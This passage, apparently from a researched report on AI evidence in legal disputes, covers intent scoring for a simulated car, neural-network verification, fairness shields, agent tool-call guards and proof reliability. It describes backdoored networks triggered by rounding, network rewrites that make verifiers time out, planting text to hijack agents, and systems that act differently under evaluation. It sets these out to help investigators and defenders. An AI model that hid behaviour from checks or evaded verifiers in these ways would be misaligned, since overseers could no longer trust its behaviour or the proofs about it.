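The comparison should also include only reasonable alternatives, because a car could avoid most collisions by never moving. In their case study, Cano Córdoba and colleagues excluded policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres.

### A pedestrian behind a truck

In the case study, a simulated car hit a pedestrian at a crossing where the road was slippery and a parked truck blocked the view. The researchers required a scope of at least 0.5 for any finding. If that was met, a quotient of at least 0.75 was evidence of intentional behaviour, and one of at most 0.25 was evidence of unintentional behaviour.

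For the crash, the quotient was 0.73 and the scope only 0.18, so the result was inconclusive. The software then generated variations of the crash, five at a time, with a different slippery stretch, a more or less cautious pedestrian, or no truck. After 20 variations, the average quotient had risen to 0.84 and the scope to 0.50, just enough for a finding of intentional behaviour. This took a little over five minutes on an ordinary computer.

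A comparison of three cars in the same crash gave these results:

| Car's design | Scenarios analysed | Quotient | Scope | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits the pedestrian if it gets the chance | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | intentional |
| Ignores the pedestrian | 100 (the limit) | 0.53 | 0.64 | none |
| Drives cautiously | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | not intentional |

The descriptions of the designs come from Cano Córdoba's 2025 thesis, *Towards Responsible AI*, which also states that the first car and the crash were handcrafted to illustrate the method. The scores match the designs, but that is a modest test. According to the thesis, proper validation would compare the scores with people's judgements of intent.

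The finding against the first car also rests on 20 hypothetical crashes, and the real crash was inconclusive. With a human driver, this would resemble character evidence, which courts often distrust as proof of what someone did on a particular day. Such evidence is stronger for software, because the same policy controlled the car in every scenario.

An opposing expert should also check the definition of the harm. In both the paper and the thesis, the printed formula for a collision is true if the car and the pedestrian are within five metres of each other along the street *or* across it. That would count a car 50 metres down the road as a collision. The "or" is presumably a misprint for "and", but if the software contained the same formula, every score would be wrong.

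### From a score to legal intent

The score depends heavily on the model of the surroundings. Suppose a carmaker's expert argues that the pedestrian was so careless that even the safest policy would have had a 0.6 chance of hitting them. If the other two figures stay at 0.9 and 0.8, the quotient falls from 0.875 to 0.67 and the scope from 0.8 to 0.3. The finding no longer holds, although the car's behaviour is the same, so a dispute about intent can become one about how pedestrians behave. The method also requires the car's policy in a form that fits the model, and a neural network would first have to be translated into that form.

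The thesis suggests adjusting the thresholds to the standard of proof, which is stricter in criminal cases than in civil ones. But a higher threshold requires more single-minded behaviour, not stronger proof of it, because a quotient of 0.84 does not mean an 84% probability that the car intended the crash. The thesis calls the thresholds in the case study "reasonable arbitrary choices" and recommends that the parties agree on them in advance.

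Negligence also fits the scale poorly. The thesis treats it as a middling quotient, like the second car's 0.53. But the law compares a driver with a reasonable one, whereas the quotient compares the car with the best and worst possible policies. A car that scores 0.2 could still be negligent if a reasonable driver would have scored 0.05.

Another difficulty is that the method ignores what the system "believes". In an example from the thesis, a car misreads 30 km/h signs as 80 and speeds up. It scores high for intentional speeding although it is following the limit it detected. The thesis accepts this result because, for other road users, the fault is functionally equivalent to deliberate speeding. That is fair from their perspective, but a company that programs a car to speed has done something different from a company that sells a faulty sign reader. An investigator with access to the code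 could tell the two cases apart by checking whether the car would still have driven at 80 if it had read the sign correctly.

Side effects cause a similar problem. A car built only to arrive quickly may score high for intent to collide, because driving fast makes collisions likely. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) offers a rival definition that excludes side effects. Under this definition, an agent intends an outcome only if it wants that outcome and its decision brings the outcome about according to its own model of the world. Lawyers, however, sometimes want to count side effects. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) discusses a proposal to judge developers by "oblique" intent, which includes the indirect effects of what they set out to do.

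The thesis does add a test that brings the method closer to ordinary ideas of intent by distinguishing steady pursuit of an outcome from a momentary lapse. Under this test, a system is committed to an outcome if, from some point on, its quotient stays high for as long as the outcome is possible but not yet practically certain.

Defenders of such measures can answer that courts cannot read human minds either, and already infer intent from conduct. In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) build on this practice by proposing to score AI systems from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, self-initiated action, persistence and consistency, then average the scores. They note that the method is unvalidated and warn that a system might behave differently under evaluation. Legislators have also written about the purposes of algorithms. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System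 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) cites a UK policy paper that refers to the intent of AI systems without explaining how to determine it.

This answers the objection that a machine has no mind to examine, since a court can infer intent from behaviour alone. But it does not justify the finding in the speed-sign case. A human driver accused of deliberate speeding can offer proof that they misread the sign, and a carmaker should be able to rebut a high quotient in the same way.

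### Whose intent

Even a perfect score would describe the car, which cannot pay damages or go to prison. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) compares AI systems in tort law to dogs, which can injure people but cannot be liable. A person or company has to be liable instead, but Chiappetta and Mahari worry that nobody may qualify, because the developer may lack the required mental state and the user may be too far removed from the decision.

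*Operational Agency* (2026) therefore treats a system's behaviour as an "evidentiary bridge" to the people behind it. To connect the behaviour to those people, an investigator needs evidence about them, such as design documents, test reports and training settings. If a developer had rewarded a car for collisions, as Judson and colleagues did to train the pathological car in their soid experiment, the record of that reward would be better evidence of the developer's intent than any quotient.

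Singapore's Court of Appeal took a similar route in 2020 in *Quoine v B2C2*, a dispute over cryptocurrency contracts made by trading software. Quoine argued that the contracts were void because of a mistake the other side knew about. The court looked at what the programmer knew from the time of programming until the contract was formed, according to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading*. RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial* reports that the majority rejected Quoine's defence and reasoned that such algorithms generally do only what their programmers set them to do. The law firm Kingsley Napley says the case might have been much harder if the software had chosen its own price limits. A learned driving policy is closer to that harder case, because no programmer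 chose its response to a pedestrian behind a truck.

Many civil claims don't require proof of intent, because negligence requires only that the harm was reasonably foreseeable. The intention quotient may be more useful for showing foreseeability than for proving intent. If an investigator can find in five minutes that a car steers towards pedestrians, the manufacturer could have run the same analysis before selling the car.

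## Getting evidence about learned models

A manufacturer would have difficulty using soid to analyse a car before selling it, because the car's driving policy probably includes a neural network, and soid does not support deep ones. A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. A typical neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results, and replaces a negative total with zero. Training software adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples, so nobody writes down the rule that the network follows.

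A trained network is a program that does a fixed sequence of arithmetic, so people can prove things about it. Symbolic execution is a poor tool for this because each neuron branches on whether its total input is negative or positive. A network of 300 neurons can have up to 2³⁰⁰ paths, or about 10⁹⁰. Verifiers for neural networks therefore calculate with ranges of values instead of following each path separately.

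### A box around one case

Most of these proofs concern a local property, which is that the decision stays the same for every input in a box around a particular case. Suppose a lender's network takes an applicant's income, *x*₁, and debt, *x*₂, both in units of $100,000. The network has one neuron, *h* = max(0, 2*x*₁ − *x*₂), and approves the loan if the score *h* − 0.4 is positive. An applicant with an income of $50,000 and a debt of $20,000 scores 0.4.

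Would she still be approved if each figure were wrong by up to $10,000? Her income is then somewhere in [0.4, 0.6] and her debt in [0.1, 0.3]. Interval propagation pushes these ranges through the network one operation at a time:

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| 2*x*₁ | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 | 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1 |
| *h* | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Score, *h* − 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

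The score is positive throughout the box, so the lender approves every applicant in it. This four-line proof covers infinitely many inputs. It would help a lender answer a complaint that a small data error had changed a decision. It does not show that approval was the right decision, or what the lender would decide for applicants outside the box.

### Why the bounds loosen

If we add a second neuron, *g* = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂), and let the score be *h* − *g* − 0.05, then *g* lies in [0.1, 0.5] over the same box. The lowest possible score appears to be 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.05 = −0.05, so the proof fails even though the property is true. Both neurons are positive everywhere in the box, so *h* − *g* = (2*x*₁ − *x*₂) − (*x*₁ − *x*₂) = *x*₁, and the score is never below 0.35.

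The calculation went wrong because it combined the lowest *h*, which requires an income of $40,000, with the highest *g*, which requires an income of $60,000. No applicant has both incomes. Such errors can accumulate from layer to layer, so in a deep network the computed range may become too wide to prove anything. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) warns that such methods can make "stupid mistakes" through severe overestimates, although they work well in practice.

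One remedy is to split the box into pieces and check each one. If income is between 0.4 and 0.5, *h* lies in [0.5, 0.9] and *g* in [0.1, 0.4], so the score is at least 0.05. If income is between 0.5 and 0.6, the score is at least 0.15. Together, these bounds prove the property for the whole box. This method, called branch-and-bound, calculates bounds, splits any piece where they are inconclusive, and repeats until every piece has a proof, some piece yields a counterexample, or time runs out.

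Better bounds reduce the need for splitting. The leading tools carry formulas in terms of the inputs through the network instead of numbers, so terms can cancel as *x*₂ did above. A neuron whose total *z* could have either sign is harder to bound, because the slope of max(0, *z*) changes at zero. If *z* lies between −1 and 1, a tool can bound the neuron's output between 0 and the line (*z* + 1)/2, but this range includes values the neuron can't produce. Splitting into the cases *z* ≤ 0 and *z* ≥ 0 makes the bounds exact for that neuron, but 30 such neurons could require over a billion cases.

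### What verifiers can handle

Researchers compare these tools at an annual competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, counted eight teams and 16 sets of problems in the main track. For 2026, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, reported 13 tools and 24 sets. That year's winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the main track's 3,373 problems, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. A tool that two researchers built in two months using Anthropic's Claude Code came second, with 92%.

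Nearly a third of the problems come from one set of tiny sentence classifiers, all of which the winner solved. Without that set, its share is 91%. The results also vary a good deal by type of network:

| Network | Parameters | Time limit per problem | Solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 20 s | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
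| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 s | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 480 s | 36 of 45 |
| Image classifiers, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
| VGG-16, image classifier | 138 million | about 20 min | 18 of 18 |

Size is evidently a poor guide to difficulty. The type of arithmetic matters, and transformers, the design behind language models, use more complicated operations than max(0, *z*). The size of the box also matters, and the transformer problems allow each colour value in an image to change by only 1/255. A lower-placed tool reported proofs for all 200 of these problems, but the set contains few false properties that would expose a faulty verifier. For the traffic signs, the tools found counterexamples in all 36 problems they solved and proved no properties. A carmaker could not rely on such a network to read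 a speed limit correctly under every small disturbance.

A box can also cover everything a system might encounter if the system has few inputs. One set of 12 problems concerns controllers with two to six inputs and at most about 4,000 parameters. Each problem requires a safety property to hold across the whole bounded range of states, and the winner solved all of them. Many credit models are closer to these controllers than to an image classifier.

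Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this can reduce its accuracy. Six image classifiers in the competition were trained this way. One of them classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and for 66.0% a verifier could prove that no change of up to 2/255 would alter the correct answer. A version trained to withstand changes of 8/255 classified only 57.2% correctly. Even with this training, 5% of 60,000 checks on the six networks were still undecided after 1,000 seconds each.

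ReluSplitter, another entry among the problem sets, rewrites a network to make it harder to verify without changing the function it computes. A controller could give an investigator the rewritten network and let the verifier time out. The investigator should therefore ask for the network the controller committed to before the decision.

### Changing only a protected attribute

Local properties concern errors in the data. A person who complains of discrimination wants to know something else: would the decision have been different if they had been of another sex or race? A model is individually fair in this sense if changing only the protected attribute never changes the decision. (Broader definitions also require similar treatment of people who are merely similar.)

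To check whether a protected attribute changes a model's decisions, a verifier gives two copies of the model inputs that differ only in that attribute and searches for a case where the decisions differ. Suppose a lender approves an applicant if 0.02 × income + 0.05 × *a* is at least 1, where income is in thousands of dollars and *a* is 1 for men and 0 for women. Men need an income of $47,500, while women need $50,000. The verifier can return an income of $48,000 as a counterexample. An investigator can then find the full range, from $47,500 to $50,000, and check whether the complainant's income falls inside it. This analysis covers everyone in that range, whereas Kroll and colleagues' zero-knowledge check with the gender reversed covered one applicant.

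Software support for such questions is recent. The competition's original format could not express a property about several runs of the same network, but according to Ladner and colleagues, its 2026 replacement was designed to allow this. NNV, which placed fifth, now covers fairness as well. The same technique can check that a higher income never lowers a credit score, which also involves comparing two runs.

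A lender can pass the test trivially by removing sex from the inputs. The model then gives the same result to a man and a woman whose other data are identical, but some of those data, such as occupation, may act as proxies for sex. A proof of individual fairness is therefore most informative when the model receives the protected attribute, or when the investigator also varies the inputs that are correlated with it.

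### Group measures that conflict

Group fairness measures compare how a system treats whole groups. *Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) defines several of them from counts. Demographic parity compares the share of applicants approved in each group. Equal opportunity compares the share approved among those who truly qualify, such as borrowers who would repay.

Take 100 applicants from group A, of whom 60 would repay, and 100 from group B, of whom 30 would. A lender approves 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would default, whichever group they belong to:

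| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, among those who would repay | 48 of 60 (80%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Approved, among those who would default | 8 of 40 (20%) | 14 of 70 (20%) |
| Approved, among all applicants | 56% | 38% |
| Repay, among those approved | 48 of 56 (86%) | 24 of 38 (63%) |

The lender satisfies equal opportunity and makes mistaken approvals at the same rate in both groups. It fails demographic parity by 18 percentage points, and an approval is a less reliable sign of repayment in group B.

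No adjustment can make all four rows equal. Let *t* be the approval rate among those who would repay, *f* the rate among those who would default, and *b* the share of a group who would repay. The group's overall approval rate is *tb* + *f*(1 − *b*), or *f* + (*t* − *f*)*b*. If *t* and *f* are the same for both groups, the overall rates differ by (*t* − *f*) times the difference in *b*. This is zero only if the groups repay equally often or if *t* = *f*, meaning the lender's decisions are unrelated to repayment. The share of approved applicants who repay, in the last row, is *tb* / (*tb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). It also differs between groups with different *b*, because it rises with *b* unless the lender never approves a defaulter.

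Some pairs of measures can be satisfied together, but doing so has drawbacks. The lender could satisfy both demographic parity and equal opportunity by approving more applicants in group B who would default, leaving them with debts they can't pay. An expert who reports that a system "is fair" has therefore chosen a measure, and an opposing expert may be able to show from the same data that the system fails another.

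Group fairness measures such as demographic parity depend on who applies, unlike individual fairness. A proof about the model alone cannot establish them, because a lender that fails demographic parity in one town would pass it with the same model in a town where both groups repay equally often. A prover has to assume a population, and the proof is only as reliable as that assumption. The alternative is to measure the decisions as the system makes them.

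### Monitoring and correcting decisions

A run-time monitor for demographic parity needs only four counters, for the applicants and approvals in each of two groups. After every decision it updates the gap between the approval rates and raises an alarm if the gap exceeds a limit. The controller has to record group membership, which some organisations avoid doing. Early figures also mean little, because after four decisions about a group, its approval rate can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. Equal opportunity is harder to monitor because it depends on who would have repaid, and a lender never finds that out about the people it refuses.

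Monitors only detect unfairness, while a fairness shield also corrects it by overriding some of the model's decisions before they reach the applicant. Suppose the approval rates of groups A and B may differ by at most 0.1 after 20 applications. After 19, the lender has approved six of ten people in group A and four of nine in group B. The last applicant is from group B, and the model recommends refusal. Refusing would put group B's rate at 4/10 and the gap at 0.2, so the shield approves the loan, which reduces the gap to 0.1.

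Cano and colleagues also make the shield account for future decisions by calculating backwards from the final one. They assign an infinite penalty to an unfair final count and a fixed penalty to each override. At every earlier point, the shield picks the option with the lowest expected future penalty. The calculation depends only on the counters, not the order in which people applied, so preparing a shield for 100 decisions took about a second.

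In tests on four well-known datasets about income, reoffending, credit and bank marketing, models without a shield broke the demographic parity limit in 44% of cases and the equal opportunity limit in 65%. With a shield, they always met the limit at the end of the run. The loss of accuracy was mostly small for demographic parity, but it exceeded 50% for equal opportunity between men and women in the German credit data. The larger loss is presumably because the shield must guarantee the result before information about who truly qualified is available.

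Meeting the limit in every period does not guarantee meeting it overall. Suppose that in one quarter a lender refuses all its applicants, one from group A and 99 from group B, and in the next it approves everyone, 99 from group A and one from group B. The gap between the groups' approval rates is zero in both quarters, but over the half-year the lender approves 99% of group A and 1% of group B. In simulations of ten periods, repeating the same shield kept demographic parity in 96% of runs, while a shield recalculated from the accumulated counts kept it in all of them. An investigator should therefore ask which period a fairness figure covers and recalculate it for other periods.

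*Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) proposes a newer, gentler design that overrides decisions at random, with a probability that grows with the imbalance. Under one of its formulas, 4(*m* − 0.5)², an approval share *m* of 0.6 gives a 4% chance of overriding the next approval, and a share of 0.8 gives 36%. In tests on three datasets, the average gap after 500 decisions was 0.026, compared with 0.036 and 0.072 for two of the earlier shields. The energy shield made about 25 overrides per 500 decisions, compared with 24 and 6 for the other two, but it stays within the short-term limit only with high probability.

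Both kinds of shield conflict with individual fairness. In the example with 20 applications, the last applicant got the loan because she belonged to group B and came last. An identical applicant from group A would have been refused, and a court might regard that as discrimination in its own right. Anyone who installs a shield should log the model's recommendation, the override and any random seed, because otherwise an investigator will attribute the shield's decisions to the model.

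### What resists proof in a language model

Language models are hard to verify both because they have so many possible inputs and because the property to be proved is difficult to state. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only query the model would have to try every prompt in the worst case, so a proof is feasible only if a compact formal description covers the inputs. Verifiers that analyze the model's internals do not yet scale to a whole language model, as Ladner and Althoff (2026) note in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*.

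The second problem, stating the property to be proved, would remain even with more computing power. "The summary is faithful to the medical report" and "the advice is not misleading" are standards, like "undue hardship", not formulas. Even a local property is hard to state. A small change to an image can be defined naturally in terms of pixels, but a small change to a sentence should be one that preserves its meaning. Researchers use a substitute they can calculate, such as replacing a word with a dictionary synonym. When Ladner and Althoff replaced one word this way, GPT-2, a small model from 2019, changed its prediction of the next token in 21% of cases. Some of those changes may be harmless, since two different words can continue a sentence equally well.

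The sentence classifiers in the verification competition illustrate a workaround. Their designers generated rewordings of a sentence, used a language model to turn each into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box containing them all. The verifier then checked whether a small classifier gave the same answer throughout the box. It did in 418 of the 1,080 problems. The other 662 had counterexamples, but these may not correspond to real sentences. The proofs do not cover the language model that produced the numbers, and they may miss rewordings that nobody generated, since these can fall outside the box.

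Narrow uses are easier to check. If an agency only sends a model one fixed form, with a whole-dollar income from 0 to 20,000 and a box that is ticked or blank, there are 40,002 possible prompts. The agency can run them all, and if the model's arithmetic is reproducible, the results show what the model will do with every possible version of that form. Adding a single free-text field would create too many possible prompts to run.

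### Proving the code around the model

Much of the harm a language model can do passes through ordinary software. An AI agent, for instance, acts by requesting tool calls, such as issuing a refund or updating a record, and a separate program carries them out. That program can check each request first. Suppose a benefits agency lets a language model propose decisions but sends them through this code:

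```
if proposal == "refuse" and finding and not signed_off:
    result = "hold for caseworker"
else:
    result = proposal
```

As before, `finding` means that the state holds a federal finding of disability, and `signed_off` means that a caseworker has agreed. A solver can let `proposal` take any value and prove that no unsigned refusal reaches an applicant with a finding. The proof therefore holds for any language model, including one that an attacker has manipulated. It does not rule out wrongful refusals of people without a finding, or false statements in the letter.

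*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) generalises this division. A "skill" is a package of instructions and scripts for an agent. Metere, whose consultancy develops software for checking skills, treats the language model as an adversary that may request anything and does not try to verify it. The goal is to prove that every capability the agent uses or requests, such as network access, is on a declared list. One tool analyses the scripts, another rejects undeclared requests, and a third searches possible sequences of actions. Ten capabilities and eight steps give 11⁸ (about 214 million) sequences, which is few enough to check.

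This approach assumes that the program intercepts every request. If the agent can reach the database by another route, the proof does not cover that access. A list of capabilities also does not restrict how the agent uses them, so an agent with permission to send email can still send a medical file to the wrong person.

More precise rules need facts about the case and its history. A limit of $100 per refund does not stop an agent from issuing fifty refunds of $99. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a system whose rules permit, require or forbid tool calls using trusted records and a journal of earlier events. It can require that an order belongs to the customer who logged in, or that the agent makes a change only once even if it retries after an unclear response. The system does not treat text returned by a tool as evidence, so an attacker cannot unlock an action by planting a false statement in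 a web page. Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, verifies the proofs once, when developers build the policy, so each call needs only a quick check of the rules.

Attackers can also target an agent's memory, because the agent may act weeks later on something a stranger wrote. *PerMIT* (2026) gives Lean proofs that an agent's actions are protected from such tampering, whatever strategy the agent follows. Its documentation distinguishes the results checked in Lean, which cover a single user, from those proved only on paper, and lists ten points about how the formal model relates to the system. An investigator should ask for a similar list with any proof about an agent.

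### Choosing for each step

Few systems consist of a single model, so a controller can choose a different kind of evidence for each step. An agency that uses AI to process disability claims might divide the work like this:

| Step | Approach | Evidence for an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Read a doctor's letter | Monitor a language model in use | Error rate on a random sample that caseworkers also read |
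| Flag possible fraud | Prove properties of a small network | No flag depends on sex alone, for any input in a stated range |
| Apply the income limit | Replace the model with code written from the statute | Proof for every applicant |
| Send the decision | Prove the wrapper | No refusal goes out without the required signature |

Replacing a learned model with a simpler program or model is worth considering first, because it can make the other proofs easy or unnecessary. An agency doesn't need a learned model to compare an income with a legal limit. If the rule has to come from data, the agency can use a model that adds up weighted inputs and can prove properties of it by reading the weights. For example, a higher income never lowers the score if the weight on income is positive, and changing the applicant's sex never changes the decision if the weight on sex is zero. A small decision tree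 is almost as easy to check, since a solver can go through all its branches.

The usual objection to simple models is that they make more mistakes. A controller can measure this by running both models on the same past cases. Suppose the network gets 500 of 10,000 applications wrong and the simple model gets 520 wrong. The agency would make 20 more errors with the simple model but could find and explain all 520, and many people would consider that worthwhile when each applicant has a right of appeal. If the simple model got 1,500 wrong, insisting on it would harm 1,000 more people in order to have a proof. The network would then be the better choice, provided that a wrapper sends its refusals to a caseworker and a monitor counts how many the caseworker reverses.

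## Checking whether a proof can be relied on

Suppose the state presents a proof that the repaired income test never refuses an eligible applicant with a federal finding of disability on file. An expert for the applicant would examine the proof's trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for the conclusion to hold in practice. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, divides the base into formal models of parts of the system, unmodelled parts, and the tools that check the proof. In the income test, the solver's formula is a model of the code, the benefits database is an unmodelled part, and the solver is a tool. The specification also belongs to the base, because no tool can confirm that it matches what the law requires.

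Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each stores copies of the same data on several servers and has to keep them consistent. The researchers found 16 bugs:

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
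| Specification | 2 | It allowed a server to carry out one request twice |
| Unverified code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A crash at the wrong moment erased stored data |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported that any program had passed |

Fonseca and colleagues found no mistakes in the verified protocols, the rules by which the servers coordinate. Users of four comparable systems without proofs reported 12 protocol bugs in one year. The researchers explain that a verified part can fail only if the programmer makes a mistake and a fault in the specification or the verifier hides it. The three verified systems were research prototypes, so commercial software may have a different mix of bugs, but the table is a good guide to where an expert should look first.

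### Breaking the program on purpose

Networks sometimes deliver a message twice, so a server needs to recognise duplicates. IronFleet's code did this, but its specification did not require it. When Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, the program still passed verification. The developers did not consider this a bug, because they had a different understanding of the property they had proved, and they added a comment to the code to explain what the property left out. An agency would have been wrong to rely on the proof to rule out double payments.

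An expert can check any proof the same way, by deliberately breaking the program and running the verifier again. If the proof still succeeds, the specification does not cover whatever the change broke. The proof about the income test would still succeed even if the program's last line approved everybody, because the specification covers only wrongful refusals. That gap does not harm an applicant who was refused, but an auditor of public spending would object to it.

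Some checks succeed whatever the program does. A sample program for Chapar was supposed to confirm that anyone who could see the announcement of a photo could also see the photo. Instead, it tested for the announcement, and it ran that test only when the announcement was there, so the test always passed. The developers agreed to correct it.

Assumptions that can't be true are worse, because any statement can be proved from them. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, describe a programmer who means to declare a natural number below 10 but types 0 instead of 10. No natural number is below 0, so the proof software will accept a proof of any statement. Proving that at least one value satisfies the assumption guards against this.

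### From the proved text to the running program

A published hash can show that the agency holds the source code that the proof covers. But the computer runs a compiler's translation of that code, and the translation can contain errors. An earlier study, which Fonseca and colleagues summarise, tested 11 C compilers with randomly generated programs and found more than 325 bugs.

Eleven of the bugs were in CompCert, a compiler with a proof that its output behaves as the source code says. CompCert compiled one short function, without warning, into code that returned 0 where the rules of C require 1. This bug and five like it were in the unverified front end, which prepares the source text for the verified part. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to cover more of the front end. After that, the testers spent about six years of processor time on CompCert and found no more wrong output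 in the development version, though they still found it in every other compiler they tested.

Some of CompCert remains unproved. *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021) lists the code that handles certain C features and the code that copies blocks of memory among the unproved parts. Berard and Kreckel (2026), in *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform*, describe how their employer, Framatome, deals with this in software that shuts down nuclear reactors. Engineers draw a diagram of the control logic, and a generator turns it into C. A second program, which shares no code with the generator, checks the C against the diagram before CompCert compiles it. Framatome avoids CompCert's unproved extensions, and Berard and Kreckel have now extended the proof to memory copying in a variant of the compiler.

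### Networks that change with the hardware

For a neural network, the gap between the proof and the running program often comes from rounding. Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that verifiers that handled rounding carelessly certified false claims. The paper describes how to search for inputs that violate a certified property and how to build networks that mislead a verifier. Most verifiers now allow for rounding in their own calculations, so their bounds on the exact mathematical network are correct.

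A proof about a network in exact arithmetic may not hold when the network is run, because computers round numbers. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) demonstrates this by adding a neuron that computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. The exact answer is 1, but a computer using 32-bit floating-point numbers cannot store 2²⁴ + 1, so it rounds it down and gets 0. The neuron's output therefore depends on the arithmetic the computer uses, and the researchers used it to trigger a backdoor that makes the network misclassify its inputs. One of these networks read handwritten digits with 98.11% accuracy in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit.

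Another backdoor depended on the order in which numbers were added. On a graphics processor running the same software, the network with this backdoor scored 0.11% when it received images one at a time and 98.11% when it received them ten at a time. The researchers tested eight verifiers in ten configurations. All of them caught this second backdoor, but they all missed the first and a harder version of the second, which none of the test computers happened to trigger.

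These networks were sabotaged. In an honest network, rounding should matter only for cases very close to the cut-off, but the controller supplies the network and may have a motive to hide something. Szász and colleagues offer no repaired verifier, but they show that simple interval bounds are reliable if the verifier does its additions in the same order, and with the same precision and rounding, as the deployed system. An expert should therefore ask which arithmetic the proof is based on and which the server uses. This is easier to answer if the system uses whole-number arithmetic, which also makes decisions easier to replay.

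### What the proof assumes about its surroundings

Most of the bugs Fonseca and colleagues found came from false assumptions about the network, disk or memory. Chapar was designed for a reliable network, but its servers communicated by a method that can lose or duplicate messages. Verdi erased its old saved data before the new data was safely on disk. A user could also insert a second command into Verdi by putting a line break in the first. In a benefits system, someone might do this by typing in a free-text field. Verdi also crashed in code generated from its verified part, because the proof did not cover how much memory that code would need.

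AI-written proofs have the same weakness. *Lean* (de Moura, 2026), a talk by the creator of the Lean programming language, reports that in February 2026 a general-purpose AI system rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved the code correct for every possible input. Later, *who watches the watchers* (kirancodes.me) reported that a 156-byte ZIP file makes the new program, lean-zip, write past the end of a block of memory. The fault was in the runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs depend on. The program's archive reader, which the proof did not cover, also used a file's stated size without checking it, so an attacker could make the program fail.

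Testing is the right way to check the specification, the verification tools and the connecting code. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that concentrates on these parts. It duplicates messages, interrupts disk writes and simulates operating system errors, and it detects 13 of the 16 bugs. A controller that presents a proof should also be able to present such test results.

### When the tool is wrong

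IronFleet's build tool could report any program as verified, even one that asserted something false. The package combined a 64-bit solver with 32-bit libraries, so the solver crashed. The build tool read the line reporting no errors and stopped before the line about the crash. The developers have fixed this fault. An expert can check for similar ones by giving the whole set of tools a false statement and seeing whether they reject it.

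The three tool bugs were all outside the core that does the reasoning, but cores have bugs too. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes how a misplaced check in a leading SMT solver could have invalidated proofs about zero-knowledge programs. TBTL fixed the bug, which it had found while testing its own verifier. soid, the tool for querying a program after a crash, depends on the solver Z3 and, in its published tests, on KLEE-Float for symbolic execution. Judson and colleagues designed soid to exchange formulas in a standard format, so an opposing expert could give the same formula to a different solver. Switching solvers would not reveal a mistake in the formula itself, which comes from KLEE-Float.

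### A large tool searches, a small one checks

If a solver finds a counterexample, anyone can check it by running the program on that input. A claim that no counterexample exists is harder to check, because the solver may have ruled out millions of cases. A proof certificate solves this by recording the reasoning in steps so simple that a small separate program can check them. In *SoK*, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) say the test of a formal method is whether it produces something that a second, independent tool could check.

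The lender's network with two neurons shows what a certificate contains. Income *x*₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, debt *x*₂ lies between 0.1 and 0.3, and the score is *h* − *g* − 0.05, where *h* = max(0, 2*x*₁ − *x*₂) and *g* = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂). A certificate that the score is always positive could read:

1. *x*₁ − *x*₂ is at least 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, so *g* = *x*₁ − *x*₂.
2. *h* is at least 2*x*₁ − *x*₂, because a maximum is never less than either of its terms.
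3. Subtracting, *h* − *g* is at least *x*₁, which is at least 0.4.
4. The score is therefore at least 0.35.

The checker only has to confirm some additions and comparisons. A wrong step would fail the check, so it doesn't matter how the verifier found the steps or whether it has bugs. If the verifier had to split the box into pieces, the certificate gives an argument for each piece, and the checker also confirms that the pieces cover the box. Marabou, a network verifier, can produce certificates of this kind. The certificates can become very long for hard problems. They also apply to the network computed in exact arithmetic, so they would not have exposed the backdoors that react to rounding.

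Proof assistants such as Lean and Coq (now called Rocq) apply the same idea to proofs of any kind. A person, a search program or an AI system can produce the proof by any method, and a small program called the kernel then checks every step. Readers have to trust only the kernel, the statement being proved and any axioms, which are assumptions the proof takes as given.

### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

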